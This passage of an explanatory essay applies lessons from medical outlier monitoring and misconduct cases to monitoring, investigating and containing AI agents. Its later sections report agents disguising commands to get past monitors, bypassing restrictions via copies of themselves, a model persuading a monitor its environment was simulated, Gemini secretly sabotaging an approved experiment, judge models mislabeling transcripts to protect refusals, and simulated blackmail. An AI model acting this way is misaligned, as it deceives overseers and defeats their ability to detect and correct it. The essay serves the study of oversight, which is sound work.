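| Chart | Detects 10 murders a year | Detects 5 murders a year | Real practices flagged |
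|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, most sensitive setting | 95–100% | 44–96% | 282 |
| CUSUM, least sensitive setting | 85–99% | 25–88% | 149 |
| Funnel plot, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 31 |
| Funnel plot, 99.9% limits | 23–98% | 0.4–55% | 2 |

If one of the 998 practices had a doctor who murdered 10 patients a year, fewer than 1 percent of flags would be correct with either CUSUM setting, as would about 3 percent of the 31 flags from the funnel plot with 95% limits. With the strictest limits, investigators would have only two or three practices to examine, but the murderer's practice might well not be among them. Even if the monitoring caught the doctor, 30 patients could have died by then. The researchers concluded that such monitoring is at best a backstop, and warned that after years of false alarms, people would be likely to ignore a true one.

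In the simulation, the chance of detecting a murderer also depended heavily on where the murderer worked. In a practice with otherwise few deaths, 5 murders a year only bring the total closer to the average. Agents that share one account could be hard to monitor for the same reason. If the log pools the work of 50 agents and one of them copies customer records, the other 49 may make the account's total look ordinary.

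### Hospital alerts and common problems

Imperial College has also run a monitoring system for hospitals since 2007, and its results look much better. Every month it compares deaths with expected deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of England's general hospital trusts. Its alerts helped to expose the failings at Mid Staffordshire. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, looked at what happened after 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The regulator asked the hospitals to investigate 154 of them, and the hospitals reported these findings:

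| Finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 51 |
| Both care and data coding that could be improved | 55 |
| Coding problems only | 22 |
| Nothing to improve | 17 |
| An unusual mix of patients | 3 |
| No review, or no cause given | 6 |

Hospitals found care that could be improved in 106 cases (69 percent). In 38 cases (25 percent), they thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes. None of these figures concerns murder or deliberate harm.

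The difference from the Shipman charts comes mostly from base rates, since nearly every hospital has something to improve and almost no doctor is a murderer. The same weak flag can therefore be a good reason to look for something to improve but a very poor reason to suspect sabotage. Suppose a flag is three times as common among agents with a given problem as among the rest, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If 40 percent of a company's agents have unclear instructions, then 67 percent of flagged agents have them. If 1 agent in 10,000 sabotages its work, only 0.03 percent of flagged agents are saboteurs.

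The 69 percent may also exaggerate what the alerts contributed. The hospitals investigated themselves, each in its own way, and they knew a regulator was waiting for an answer. Someone who reads 24 patients' records (the median number) in search of problems will usually find some. There was no comparison group of hospitals without alerts. Cecil and colleagues cite a separate review of hospital deaths that found avoidable deaths at every hospital in its sample, so unflagged hospitals might have reported problems almost as often.

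Another of their results fits this suspicion. Repeated alerts for the same condition should indicate lasting problems, but hospitals reported deficiencies in care in 52 percent of these cases, compared with 75 percent after single alerts. This is weak evidence because there were only 27 groups of repeated alerts.

Some of the mortality alerts were probably due to chance, even though the designers set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent a year for each diagnosis or procedure group at each trust. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) multiplied this rate by 135 trusts and 122 diagnosis and procedure groups. They estimated that there would be up to 17 false alarms a year, or 49 over three years, which would be 19 percent of the 255 alerts in the study period.

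They also found that deaths in the patient group in question fell from an average of 3.8 a month in the three months up to an alert to 2.5 a month in the next three. But the letters usually reached the hospitals about three months after the alert, so most of this fall came too early for the letters to have caused it. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. The rest of the fall is probably regression to the mean, since an alert by design comes just after an unusually bad run.

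### Scans of AI agents' transcripts

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own monitoring. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff discovered that set in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it.

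Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that reached the second stage was from an incident. The first stage was still useful, because it efficiently removed 98 percent of the material by checking for a precondition of the incidents. But the second stage had to be extremely accurate. If it had wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of the good transcripts, people would have had 9,200 of them to read.

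The base rate also depends on where one looks. At least 6 of 141,000 transcripts were bad in the narrower search, or one in 23,500, compared with about one in 69 million in the wider one. With the likelihood ratio of 90 from the earlier example, a flag would be correct 0.4 percent of the time in the narrower group and about once in 760,000 times in the wider one. It therefore makes sense to concentrate monitoring on situations in which an agent could do serious harm, although this risks leaving out the situation that matters, as the first search did with the fourth incident.

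The number of incidents found is a minimum, because the reviewing model may share the agent's errors and miss some incidents. Anthropic separately tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning. These would have caught all the incidents except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9 percent of their traffic and read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The company had found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but it had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

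OpenAI said that several monitors, including older models, checked each trajectory. This is better than relying on one monitor, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra checks add less than independent ones would. The monitors also caught everything that employees had reported on their own. This is a fairly easy test, since employees report what they happen to notice, and both they and the monitors may miss a well-hidden violation.

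Both companies looked for specified conduct, such as reaching outside systems or evading restrictions. Neither compared agents with their peers, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a deviation flag is true. Searching for specified conduct can produce a much higher likelihood ratio than looking for deviation, because many harmless sessions are unusual but very few contain, for example, a disguised command. Suppose disguised commands appear in 5 of the 10 bad sessions in the opening example and in only 1 of every 10,000 good ones. A search for them would miss the other five bad sessions, but it would raise about 15 flags, of which 5, or 33 percent, would be true, compared with 0.9 percent for the deviation monitor.

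## From a flag to a finding

An investigator who opens a flagged session has to find out whether the deviation is real and, if so, whether misbehavior explains it better than an innocent cause. English hospital audits have a detailed procedure for answering the first question, and courts have more experience with the second.

### The procedure for English hospitals

The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions national audits that compare hospitals in England and Wales on results such as deaths after surgery. Audit teams that find an outlier have to follow HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), the current version of a text that goes back to 2011. A result more than two standard deviations from the expected value is an "alert". The audit team reports it, and the hospital is responsible for looking into it. A result more than three standard deviations away is an "alarm"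 and sets off a longer procedure:

| Stage | Who acts | Limit in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Send the hospital's lead clinician the data and ask about errors or a justifiable explanation | Audit team | 5 |
| Reply in writing | Lead clinician | 25 |
| Review the reply, then confirm or withdraw the alarm | Audit team | 20 |
| Notify the hospital's chief executive and the authorities | Audit team | 5 |
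| Publish the result with the hospital's name | Audit team | Date of the audit's report |
| Follow up on what the hospital learned and changed | Regulator or government | No fixed limit |

The stages up to notification can take 65 working days, or 13 weeks.

The audit team withdraws an alarm only if the hospital's data were wrong and the corrected figures no longer cross the limit. The alarm stands even if a clinician has an excellent explanation, such as unusually sick patients. Confirming an alarm therefore establishes only that the figure is right, and the care may still have been good. HQIP's *What are outliers?* describes a flag as a starting point for investigation. The older *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017) used the phrase "case to answer" for a confirmed result, which sounds much more like an accusation. It also included advice from a group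 of statisticians that differences between patients can never be excluded as an explanation, however good the adjustment.

In the 2017 version, the chief executive had 10 working days to confirm that the hospital would investigate, with independent assurance that the investigation was valid. HQIP now asks for this confirmation only in Wales. An English hospital that investigates an alarm must share the outcome. The investigation needs some independence, but the regulator doesn't prescribe its form.

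Publication goes ahead on a fixed date, even if the investigation is unfinished. The audit team adds the hospital's response when it arrives, or notes that none came. Until the publication date, nobody may disclose that a hospital is an outlier, according to HQIP's summary of the October 2025 changes. The fixed date keeps hospitals from delaying bad news by investigating slowly, but the public may read about an alarm before anyone knows its cause.

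If a hospital that should submit data doesn't, HQIP treats it as an alarm-level outlier. A company should treat an agent with missing logs the same way, because otherwise an agent could avoid investigation by not leaving a record.

### Hospitals with unusual bills

American law lets private parties sue over false claims for government money and keep part of what is recovered. Integra Med Analytics, a data company, used this law against hospitals with unusual Medicare bills. Medicare pays more for patients with a major complication, and Integra looked for hospitals that often recorded three such complications: encephalopathy (a disorder of the brain), respiratory failure and severe malnutrition.

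One of Integra's suits concerned Providence, which runs 34 hospitals. Providence recorded at least one of the three complications on about 17 percent of its claims, compared with 10 percent at other hospitals. Integra had adjusted for patients' age, sex and race and for conditions in their county. It put the probability that chance explained the difference at less than a thousandth of a percent.

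In *Integra Med Analytics LLC v. Providence Health & Services* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, accepted that neither chance nor the mix of patients explained the difference, because US courts take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true when they decide whether a suit may go ahead. The judges also accepted that Providence and its consultants had encouraged doctors to use wording that supports the higher-paying codes. They still ordered the suit dismissed, because Integra hadn't ruled out the "obvious alternative explanation" that Providence had become better than other hospitals at recording complications its patients really had. The agency that runs Medicare had said that hospitals may take full advantage of any code the medical record supports. Other hospitals' rates were also rising, and by 2017 they were about where Providence's had been in 2011 or 2012.

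Integra treated a statistical flag as a finding, labeling claims false if a hospital used a code at more than twice the national rate or at a rate three percentage points higher. In the court's example, a hospital uses a code 59 percent of the time and the national rate is 55 percent. Even if the entire excess were fraud, 55 of every 59 of those claims would be genuine.

A year earlier, in *USA v. Baylor Scott & White Health, et al* (2020), a different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over $61.8 million in bills from Baylor, a Texas hospital system. That opinion shows more clearly what would have been enough. Integra had a witness, a former medical coder who said that Baylor's leadership pressured staff to code unethically, but the complaint didn't specify what the leadership told them to do. The judges contrasted this with another of Integra's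 suits, in which a physical therapist recalled being told to record 15 minutes for an evaluation that took 45 and to charge the rest as therapy, an instruction with no obvious innocent explanation.

Both courts said statistics can help support a fraud claim when the plaintiff pairs them with specific details. Neither court decided whether any fraud occurred, and neither ruling is generally binding on later cases.

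The judges' argument that rates were also rising elsewhere is weaker than they suggest, since rates would also rise if overbilling were spreading through the industry. The standard also makes it hard for outsiders to sue, because they can't read the medical records until a court lets the suit proceed, so it probably protects some hospitals that do cheat. A company investigating its own agents doesn't have this problem, because it already has the trajectories.

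Not all of Integra's suits have failed. In 2021 the Justice Department joined one against a group of New York nursing facilities, according to *DOJ Intervenes in Integra Med Analytics' $129 M Medicare Whistleblower Suit*, a statement by Integra's lawyers, Reid Collins. In May 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Affiliated Skilled Nursing Facilities to Pay $300,000* announced the settlement of another suit, which alleged needless therapy in Illinois. Several federal agencies had investigated the case, but the settlement did not determine whether the facilities were liable.

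### What a doctor knew

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerns two doctors convicted of distributing controlled drugs through their prescriptions. Under a federal regulation, a doctor may prescribe such drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The government wanted to judge the doctors by whether they had made an objectively reasonable effort to comply. The Court rejected this standard because it would make a doctor's guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical "reasonable" doctor. Once a doctor has produced some evidence of authorization, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without authorization.

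The Court reasoned that the regulation is vague and that acceptable and forbidden prescriptions are often hard to tell apart, so a weaker requirement would punish some doctors whose prescriptions were narrowly acceptable. The government objected that bad doctors could escape conviction by claiming eccentric views of what they were allowed to do, but the Court disagreed. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the doctors were guilty. Larkin (2023), in *Ruan v. United States*, reads the decision as reaffirming that the law must distinguish people who made a mistake from people who flouted it.

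Misbehavior includes accidental breaches, so a finding of misbehavior doesn't require proof that the agent broke a rule deliberately. But whether the breach was deliberate affects what to do next. If an agent emptied a protected folder because it never received the instruction to leave the folder alone, engineers have to fix how instructions are delivered. If its recorded reasoning shows that it knew about the ban and worked out a way around it, the problem is much more serious and probably affects other tasks too.

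### A nurse on too many shifts

Police arrested the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk in 2001 on suspicion of murdering patients. She received a life sentence, but a court declared her innocent in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). Part of the evidence against her was a statistician's calculation that the odds were 342 million to one against her being on duty for so many deaths and other incidents by coincidence.

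The statistician had calculated a probability for each of three wards and multiplied them, which penalizes anyone who works in several places. A nurse with an average record would have a probability of around 0.5 on each ward. Multiplying gives 0.125 after three wards and 0.001 after ten, although nothing unusual has happened. A monitor that multiplied an agent's p-values across repositories would make the same mistake. Testing a suspicion on the data that prompted it can also mislead, because a coincidence striking enough to start an investigation will look striking in any test that includes it.

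The calculation also treated all nurses as equally likely to experience incidents. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, showed that the coincidence is considerably less improbable if nurses differ in how likely they are to experience them. This is overdispersion again, and its effect can be large. Suppose an agent would be at work during an average of 2 of a company's data losses by chance, but was at work during 10. If agents differ only by luck, the probability of 10 or more is about 1 in 21,500. If their underlying rates vary for harmless reasons, following an exponential distribution with the same average, it is about 1 in 58. About seven of 400 innocent agents would then have a record that bad.

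Some such differences have mundane causes. Dotto, Gill and Mortera (2022) studied the case of Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse accused of murdering a patient in 2014. They point out that a full-time nurse works the most hours when the most deaths occur, so the death rate is higher when she is present. An agent that runs during office hours will likewise be present for most of the accidents that people cause.

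In most murder trials, everyone agrees that there was a murder and the question is who did it. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society (RSS), stress that in cases like de Berk's it is also uncertain whether anyone killed the patients. Investigators therefore have to consider whether the deaths had other causes. The RSS has major concerns about how people analyze and interpret clusters of deaths, and about the use of these clusters in criminal investigations. Likewise, a company that finds files missing and sees that one agent was active each time should check whether the files expired before asking which agent deleted them.

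### How strong the evidence has to be

In all these cases, the evidence must fit wrongdoing better than it fits the innocent explanations. The likelihood ratio used earlier for flags can measure this for any kind of evidence. A p-value can't replace it, because it measures only how improbable a result would be under chance. Providence's rate was extremely improbable under chance, but fraud and good record-keeping could both easily produce it, so it didn't help decide between them.

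In the earlier example of a monitor with a low positive predictive value, the odds that a flagged session was bad were about 1 to 111. To become 99 percent sure that it was bad, an investigator needs additional evidence that is about 11,000 times as likely under misbehavior as under the innocent explanations. More comparisons with peers will rarely provide evidence that strong. A log entry showing a deletion in a protected folder easily could, if the instruction to leave the folder alone is also on record and the investigator has checked that the log is right and that nobody lifted the ban.

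### An order of work for agents

These requirements suggest the following order for investigating an agent:

1. Check the logs against a record that the agent couldn't edit, such as a snapshot of the disk. If the "deleted" files are still there, the logging tool needs repair and the agent doesn't.
2. Recover the instructions and permissions that applied at the time, including who assigned the task and whose account the agent used.
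3. Look for an innocent cause, starting with the person who assigned the task and any recent changes to the model or its tools.
4. Replay the task with the same agent and with its peers.
5. Compare what the agent did with the written rule. This step decides whether it misbehaved.
6. Assign the cause to the model, the operator, an attacker or the data.

The checks that take the least effort come first, as in the hospital procedure. If the records from the first two steps already show a clear breach, an investigator can go straight to applying the rule and use replay only to find the cause.

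Much of the necessary evidence exists only while the agent is running. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what companies should record so that others can investigate a security incident. Their list includes all the text available to the model, its reasoning, every time it read or wrote to memory, the tools it used and could have used, and each transfer of a task from one person or agent to another. They distinguish the autonomy designers intended an agent to have from the autonomy it had during the incident. This matters when a person clicked "approve" on a deletion, because the agent may have acted within its permissions.

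Even complete logs can be misleading. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, and that clocks on different computers may be out of sync. A few seconds' difference could make it look as if an agent that tested its code before merging had merged first. Logs can also expire. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs it requires, but a compromise that an attacker builds up slowly may take longer to notice.

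Flagged hospitals get 25 working days to explain themselves, and an investigator can also ask a flagged agent for an explanation. The agent's answer is best treated as a lead to check, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything and may no longer have the information it had when it acted. Reasoning recorded before the action is better evidence, though not conclusive.

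The reader of the trajectories should preferably not know which ones the monitor flagged. The West Sussex review of death certificates lacked this precaution. A company can easily mix 10 flagged sessions with 10 unflagged ones of the same kind and remove the labels. If the reader finds as many faults in the unflagged sessions as in the flagged ones, the faults don't explain the flags. A language model can do a first reading, as in the second stage of Google's system, but it shouldn't see the labels either.

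### What replay can and cannot prove

In a replay, investigators restore the original task, files and instructions and have the agent work through them again. A replay uses the task on which the agent was flagged, unlike a test that gives all agents identical tasks. It also produces new data, so investigators can test a suspicion on events other than those that prompted it, which nobody could do in de Berk's case.

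Agents act partly at random, so a single replay is weak evidence. Suppose an agent empties a protected folder in 5 percent of its runs on a certain task. The chance of never seeing this in n replays is 0.95^n, which is about 60 percent for 10 replays. It takes 59 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. When Anthropic reran one of its four incidents, the model repeated its conduct in about 5 percent of runs.

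Failing to reproduce an agent's conduct doesn't clear the agent. If reliable logs show that it emptied a folder, it did so, even if it leaves the folder alone in the next thousand runs. Rerunning the task can only show how likely the conduct was and what made it more or less likely.

The most useful replays for finding the cause change one thing at a time. Suppose investigators suspect a document that the agent read, so they run the task 50 times with it and 50 times without it. The agent empties the folder in six runs with the document and in none without it. If the document made no difference, all six would fall in the first group only about once in 75 times. This is fairly good evidence that the document matters, and investigators could easily do another hundred runs.

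Investigators can also restart an agent from the step before the deletion, with everything it had seen up to then. This measures how likely the agent was to delete the folder once it was in that situation, but not how likely it was to get there. Both figures matter, because an agent that nearly always makes the wrong choice in a rare situation can look safe in replays of the whole task.

Running the same task with peer agents shows whether the agent or the task was unusual. If agents built on other models empty the folder just as often, the model is an unlikely cause, and it makes sense to check the shared instructions. The deletion is still misbehavior if the rule forbids it.

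An exact replay is often impossible because web pages change, suppliers retire models, and investigators have to replace payment systems and other outside services with imitations that an agent may recognize as fake. Teams of agents are even harder to replay. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident can arise from the interaction of components that each work as expected. If investigators replay one agent with recorded messages from the others, the others can't react to anything it does differently, so the interaction that caused the incident may never occur.

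### Finding the cause

A finding that an agent broke a rule doesn't determine what should change. The same emptied folder could have any of four causes:

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent repeats the conduct with clean inputs and clear instructions, and other models don't | Retrain, replace or restrict the model |
| Operator | Every model does it under these instructions, or the ban never reached the agent | Correct the instructions and permissions |
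| Attacker | The conduct stops without a certain document, message or tool result, which contains planted instructions | Block the source and find other agents that used it |
| Data | The conduct stops after someone corrects a wrong record that got there by accident | Correct the record and check what else relied on it |

Misbehavior often has several causes. An attacker may plant an instruction in a web page, a weak model may obey it, and an operator may have given the agent permission to delete folders it had no need to access. If investigators blamed only the attacker, that permission would stay in place and another attacker could use it.

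Delegation makes the origin of a problem harder to trace. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, when one agent passes a task to a second, which uses a tool run by a third party, the problem could come from the original request, the second agent's input data, the second agent itself, the tool, the communication between the agents or the deployment. An investigator can work backwards through these only if the logs show which identity made each tool call.

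### Stopping an agent before the facts are in

A full investigation with dozens of replays can take days, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* therefore recommends isolating an agent before investigating it, automatically and within minutes, once an anomaly exceeds a set severity. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators. Then it revokes the agent's credentials, because if the agent were only stopped, someone could restart it with the same permissions. Finally, it notifies the systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a safe alternative. Several people must agree before the agent goes back into service.

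Isolating an agent within minutes serves a different purpose from the procedure that allows hospitals 13 weeks. The 2017 version of the hospital guidance expressly covered batches of past data on organizations, not continuous monitoring or individual practitioners. The 13 weeks are not meant for a doctor suspected of killing patients. Closing a hospital ward also harms the patients who need it, whereas a company can often replace an agent it has isolated. Alerts can also point to real problems. Network alerts led researchers at Alibaba to discover that ROME, an agent they were training, had been using their servers for purposes nobody had requested.

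The main argument against automatic isolation is the number of false flags. With the monitor in the earlier example, isolating an agent after every flag would interrupt about 33 innocent sessions a day. Some interruptions do harm, for instance by leaving a database migration half finished. An attacker could also trigger flags to shut down a company's agents.

Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the probability. It pays on average if

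p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the flag is correct, H is the harm that isolation would prevent, and C is the cost of interrupting an innocent agent. For the same monitor, H has to be at least 111 times C. If an interruption costs $50, isolation is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $5,600 of damage. Sharif's shopping agent, with its repeated $5,000 payments, would exceed that on the second one. An agent that drafts internal reports would probably never reach it, so an engineer can look at its flag the next morning.

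A company can also lower C by restricting an agent instead of isolating it. An agent that has lost only its permission to delete files can still read, write and test code while someone checks the flag.

Containment can therefore be right even when the agent is probably innocent, so it must not count as a finding of misbehavior. If the company records an isolation as misbehavior, an agent with three false alarms will seem to have a history of offenses, which may influence how the next investigator reads its trajectories. The record should say that the company isolated the agent as a precaution and include the outcome once it is known.

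Isolation also needs a deadline. AWS requires several people to approve an agent's return but sets no time limit for the investigation, so a busy team could leave a harmless agent out of service indefinitely. HQIP limits the time for each stage up to notification, including the stages its own audit teams are responsible for. A company could allow a day to check the logs and instructions and a week for replays. If investigators have found no breach by then, they can restore the agent with closer logging.

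## How monitoring by deviation changes behavior

A monitor can change what people and agents do even if no one investigates its flags. If unusual behavior attracts attention, the easiest way to avoid attention is to stay close to the average, whether or not the average is right. This incentive, *conformity pressure*, can reduce waste, but it can also discourage good work. The best evidence comes from American medicine, where Medicare and two state governments have compared doctors with their peers and shared the results with the doctors or the public.

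### Letters to the heaviest prescribers

In 2014, Medicare wrote to doctors and nurses who prescribed far more opioids, stimulants and other tightly controlled drugs than colleagues in the same state and specialty. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of these letters. The 1,518 prescribers in the trial wrote about five times as many prescriptions as their peers. Medicare sent half of them a letter that showed this in words and charts but threatened no penalty, and sent the others nothing. Over the next 90 days, the letters' estimated effect on prescribing was an increase of 0.8 percent, which could easily be chance. The data rule out a fall of more than 1.4 percent.

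Some letters may never have reached the prescribers, since 131 of the 760 were initially returned undelivered. Medicare also chose the recipients using data from 2011 to 2013, and about one in six was no longer an outlier by 2013. Sacarny and colleagues considered the selection sound because 21 percent of these prescribers had already been under investigation for fraud or abuse. That support is weaker than it seems because, according to the same article, fraud investigators often pick their targets by similar comparisons.

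A second trial concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to agitated people with dementia, although studies link such drugs to falls, strokes and deaths. In 2015, Medicare sent three letters to each of 2,527 primary care doctors who were among the drug's heaviest prescribers, warning that they prescribed a lot compared with their peers and that their prescribing was under review. Another 2,528 doctors got letters about an unrelated regulation. OES, a US government office that evaluates such programs, reports that the warnings reduced prescribing without detectable harm. In the original evaluation, published in 2018, the reduction was substantial and lasted at least two years.

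*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) then followed these doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018. The table shows the effect of the letters per 90 days, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two health outcomes.

| Effect of the letters | Patients in nursing homes | Patients living at home |
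|---|---|---|
| Days of quetiapine | −6.7% | −14.8% |
| Share taking any quetiapine | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Share with an emergency department visit | +0.3 points (−0.3 to 0.8) | +0.1 points (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| Share who died | 0.0 points (−0.1 to 0.2) | −0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.0) |

The quetiapine letters may have worked because they came three times and mentioned a review. But the drug and the doctors also differed from those in the earlier trial, so we can't be sure.

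Harnisch and colleagues found no sign that patients needed the quetiapine they no longer got. Doctors didn't detectably switch to other antipsychotics, and nursing home patients didn't become more agitated or confused on average. However, these averages cover all the patients, and the letters changed treatment for very few of them. In nursing homes, about 6 fewer patients in every 1,000 took quetiapine. If all six had become agitated, the share of agitated patients would have risen by 0.6 percentage points, which the study could have missed, since its results are compatible with a rise of 0.8 points. The evidence is better for patients living at home. Among them, 16 fewer in every 1,000 took the drug and at most about 4 more visited an emergency department, so most of those who went without it can't have visited one as a result.

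Specialty societies had also called for less use of antipsychotics in dementia before Medicare sent any letters, so the letters pushed doctors toward a change that experts already supported for medical reasons. A company that tells an operator "your agent deletes four times as many files as its peers" often has no comparable reason to think fewer deletions would be better.

### Surgeons and sick patients

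New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for patients' risk, but surgeons know things about their patients that databases don't record. Any surgeon with a doubtful case would have been tempted to improve their score by dropping the worst patients, as in Hofer and colleagues' simulation.

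*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether surgeons did avoid such cases by comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. The study followed all elderly Medicare patients who went to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million cases, rather than only people who had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they have little influence over who has a heart attack.

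After the report cards, the share of these patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent. The entire increase was among healthier patients, those who hadn't been in hospital during the previous year. Among sicker patients, the use of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery without major surgery, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from about 9 percent. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4 percent, and their repeat heart attacks by 0.5 points from 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other.

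With report cards in place, mortality among patients who had surgery fell by about one percentage point, mainly because surgeons were operating on healthier people. If Dranove and colleagues had studied only these patients, the report cards would have looked like a success. In an earlier survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

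The study covers just two states and the first few years, so some of the change may have had other causes. With only three nearby states as the comparison group, the harm to sicker patients remained but the increase in costs was no longer statistically significant. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treated them better. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might improve.

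Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because that gives less opportunity to choose patients. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no clear shift in treatment there.

The same choice matters for agents. Suppose an agent gets 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and fails 1 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones. Its failure rate is 11 percent. If it declines all the hard tasks, its failure rate among accepted tasks drops to 2 percent, but it completes 49 tasks instead of 89. A company that counts results for all the tasks it assigned would notice the drop in completed tasks.

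### How the pressure reaches AI agents

Operators can respond to flags by narrowing what their agents may do. If an agent's file deletions set off six false alarms in a month, an engineer can stop the alarms by taking away its permission to delete files. That is sensible if the agent never needed the permission. But if the agent needed it for database migrations, someone now has to do the migrations by hand or with a tool that nobody monitors. Alerts fall in both cases, so the company should check whether the work still gets done.

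Developers can also use flags as penalties in training. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the monitor's 1,009 monthly flags would penalize sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong, so the agent would mostly learn to avoid legitimate but unusual work. Training against a monitor can also teach an agent to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. Finally, flags don't cover situations that haven't come up during monitoring. Anthropic concluded that an older Claude model had blackmailed people in simulations largely because of gaps in its safety training, and penalties for past flags don't fill such gaps.

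Using labels for training can make the labels themselves less accurate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked language models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to run a surveillance system. The models had to decide only whether the agent had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers then varied what the prompt said about how developers would use the labels:

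| Judge | Wrong labels if "non-compliant" would train refusals away | Wrong labels if "compliant" would count against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the stated use of the labels. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11 percent of calls under the first condition, but the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend, so other companies' models might fail on other subjects. When Mythos Preview could abstain, its error rate fell to 4 percent. It abstained in most cases and never gave the correct label, but a person would at least know that those transcripts still needed to be read.

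Agents can also adjust to monitoring within a single task. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its research team had approved. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, and planned to "intervene subtly" instead. It planted a file that let the experiment finish with normal-looking logs but prevented its intended effect. Across 20 runs, Gemini interfered secretly in 11 and openly in 8. A monitor that compares job logs would probably flag a cancelled job and miss the planted file, so penalizing flagged agents would discourage open resistance more than secret sabotage.

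In 12 of those 20 runs, Gemini suggested in its output that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment about as often in those runs as in the other eight. Other evidence indicates that recognizing a test can improve a model's behavior. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in an earlier simulation rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

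### How readily language models follow a majority

Magistrali and Shani's agents shifted one another's norms under instructions that rewarded agreement, but language models also follow their peers without any reward. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on three sets of questions. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, they told it that other models had given a particular wrong answer, then asked again. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer.

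| What the model was told | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave the wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Most peers gave it, but one was right | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| All four peers gave it | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| All four gave it and sounded certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |

Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo also analyzed just the answers that the model had kept when a single peer disagreed. When four peers disagreed, the model still changed 15 percent of these answers on general knowledge and 34 percent on hard science.

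When four peers answered a general knowledge question wrongly, the steadiest model changed under 2 percent of its correct answers and the least steady changed 84 percent. Model size made no clear difference, but models that knew more changed correct answers less often. Wrong peers had the largest effect on questions whose answers a model cannot check for itself, such as those about dates and numbers.

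A single correct dissenter lowered conformity by about 8 points on general knowledge and 16 on recall of facts. If one of five agents objects to deleting a folder, its objection may therefore help the others decide correctly, and a monitor that penalizes an agent for disagreeing with its peers would remove that help.

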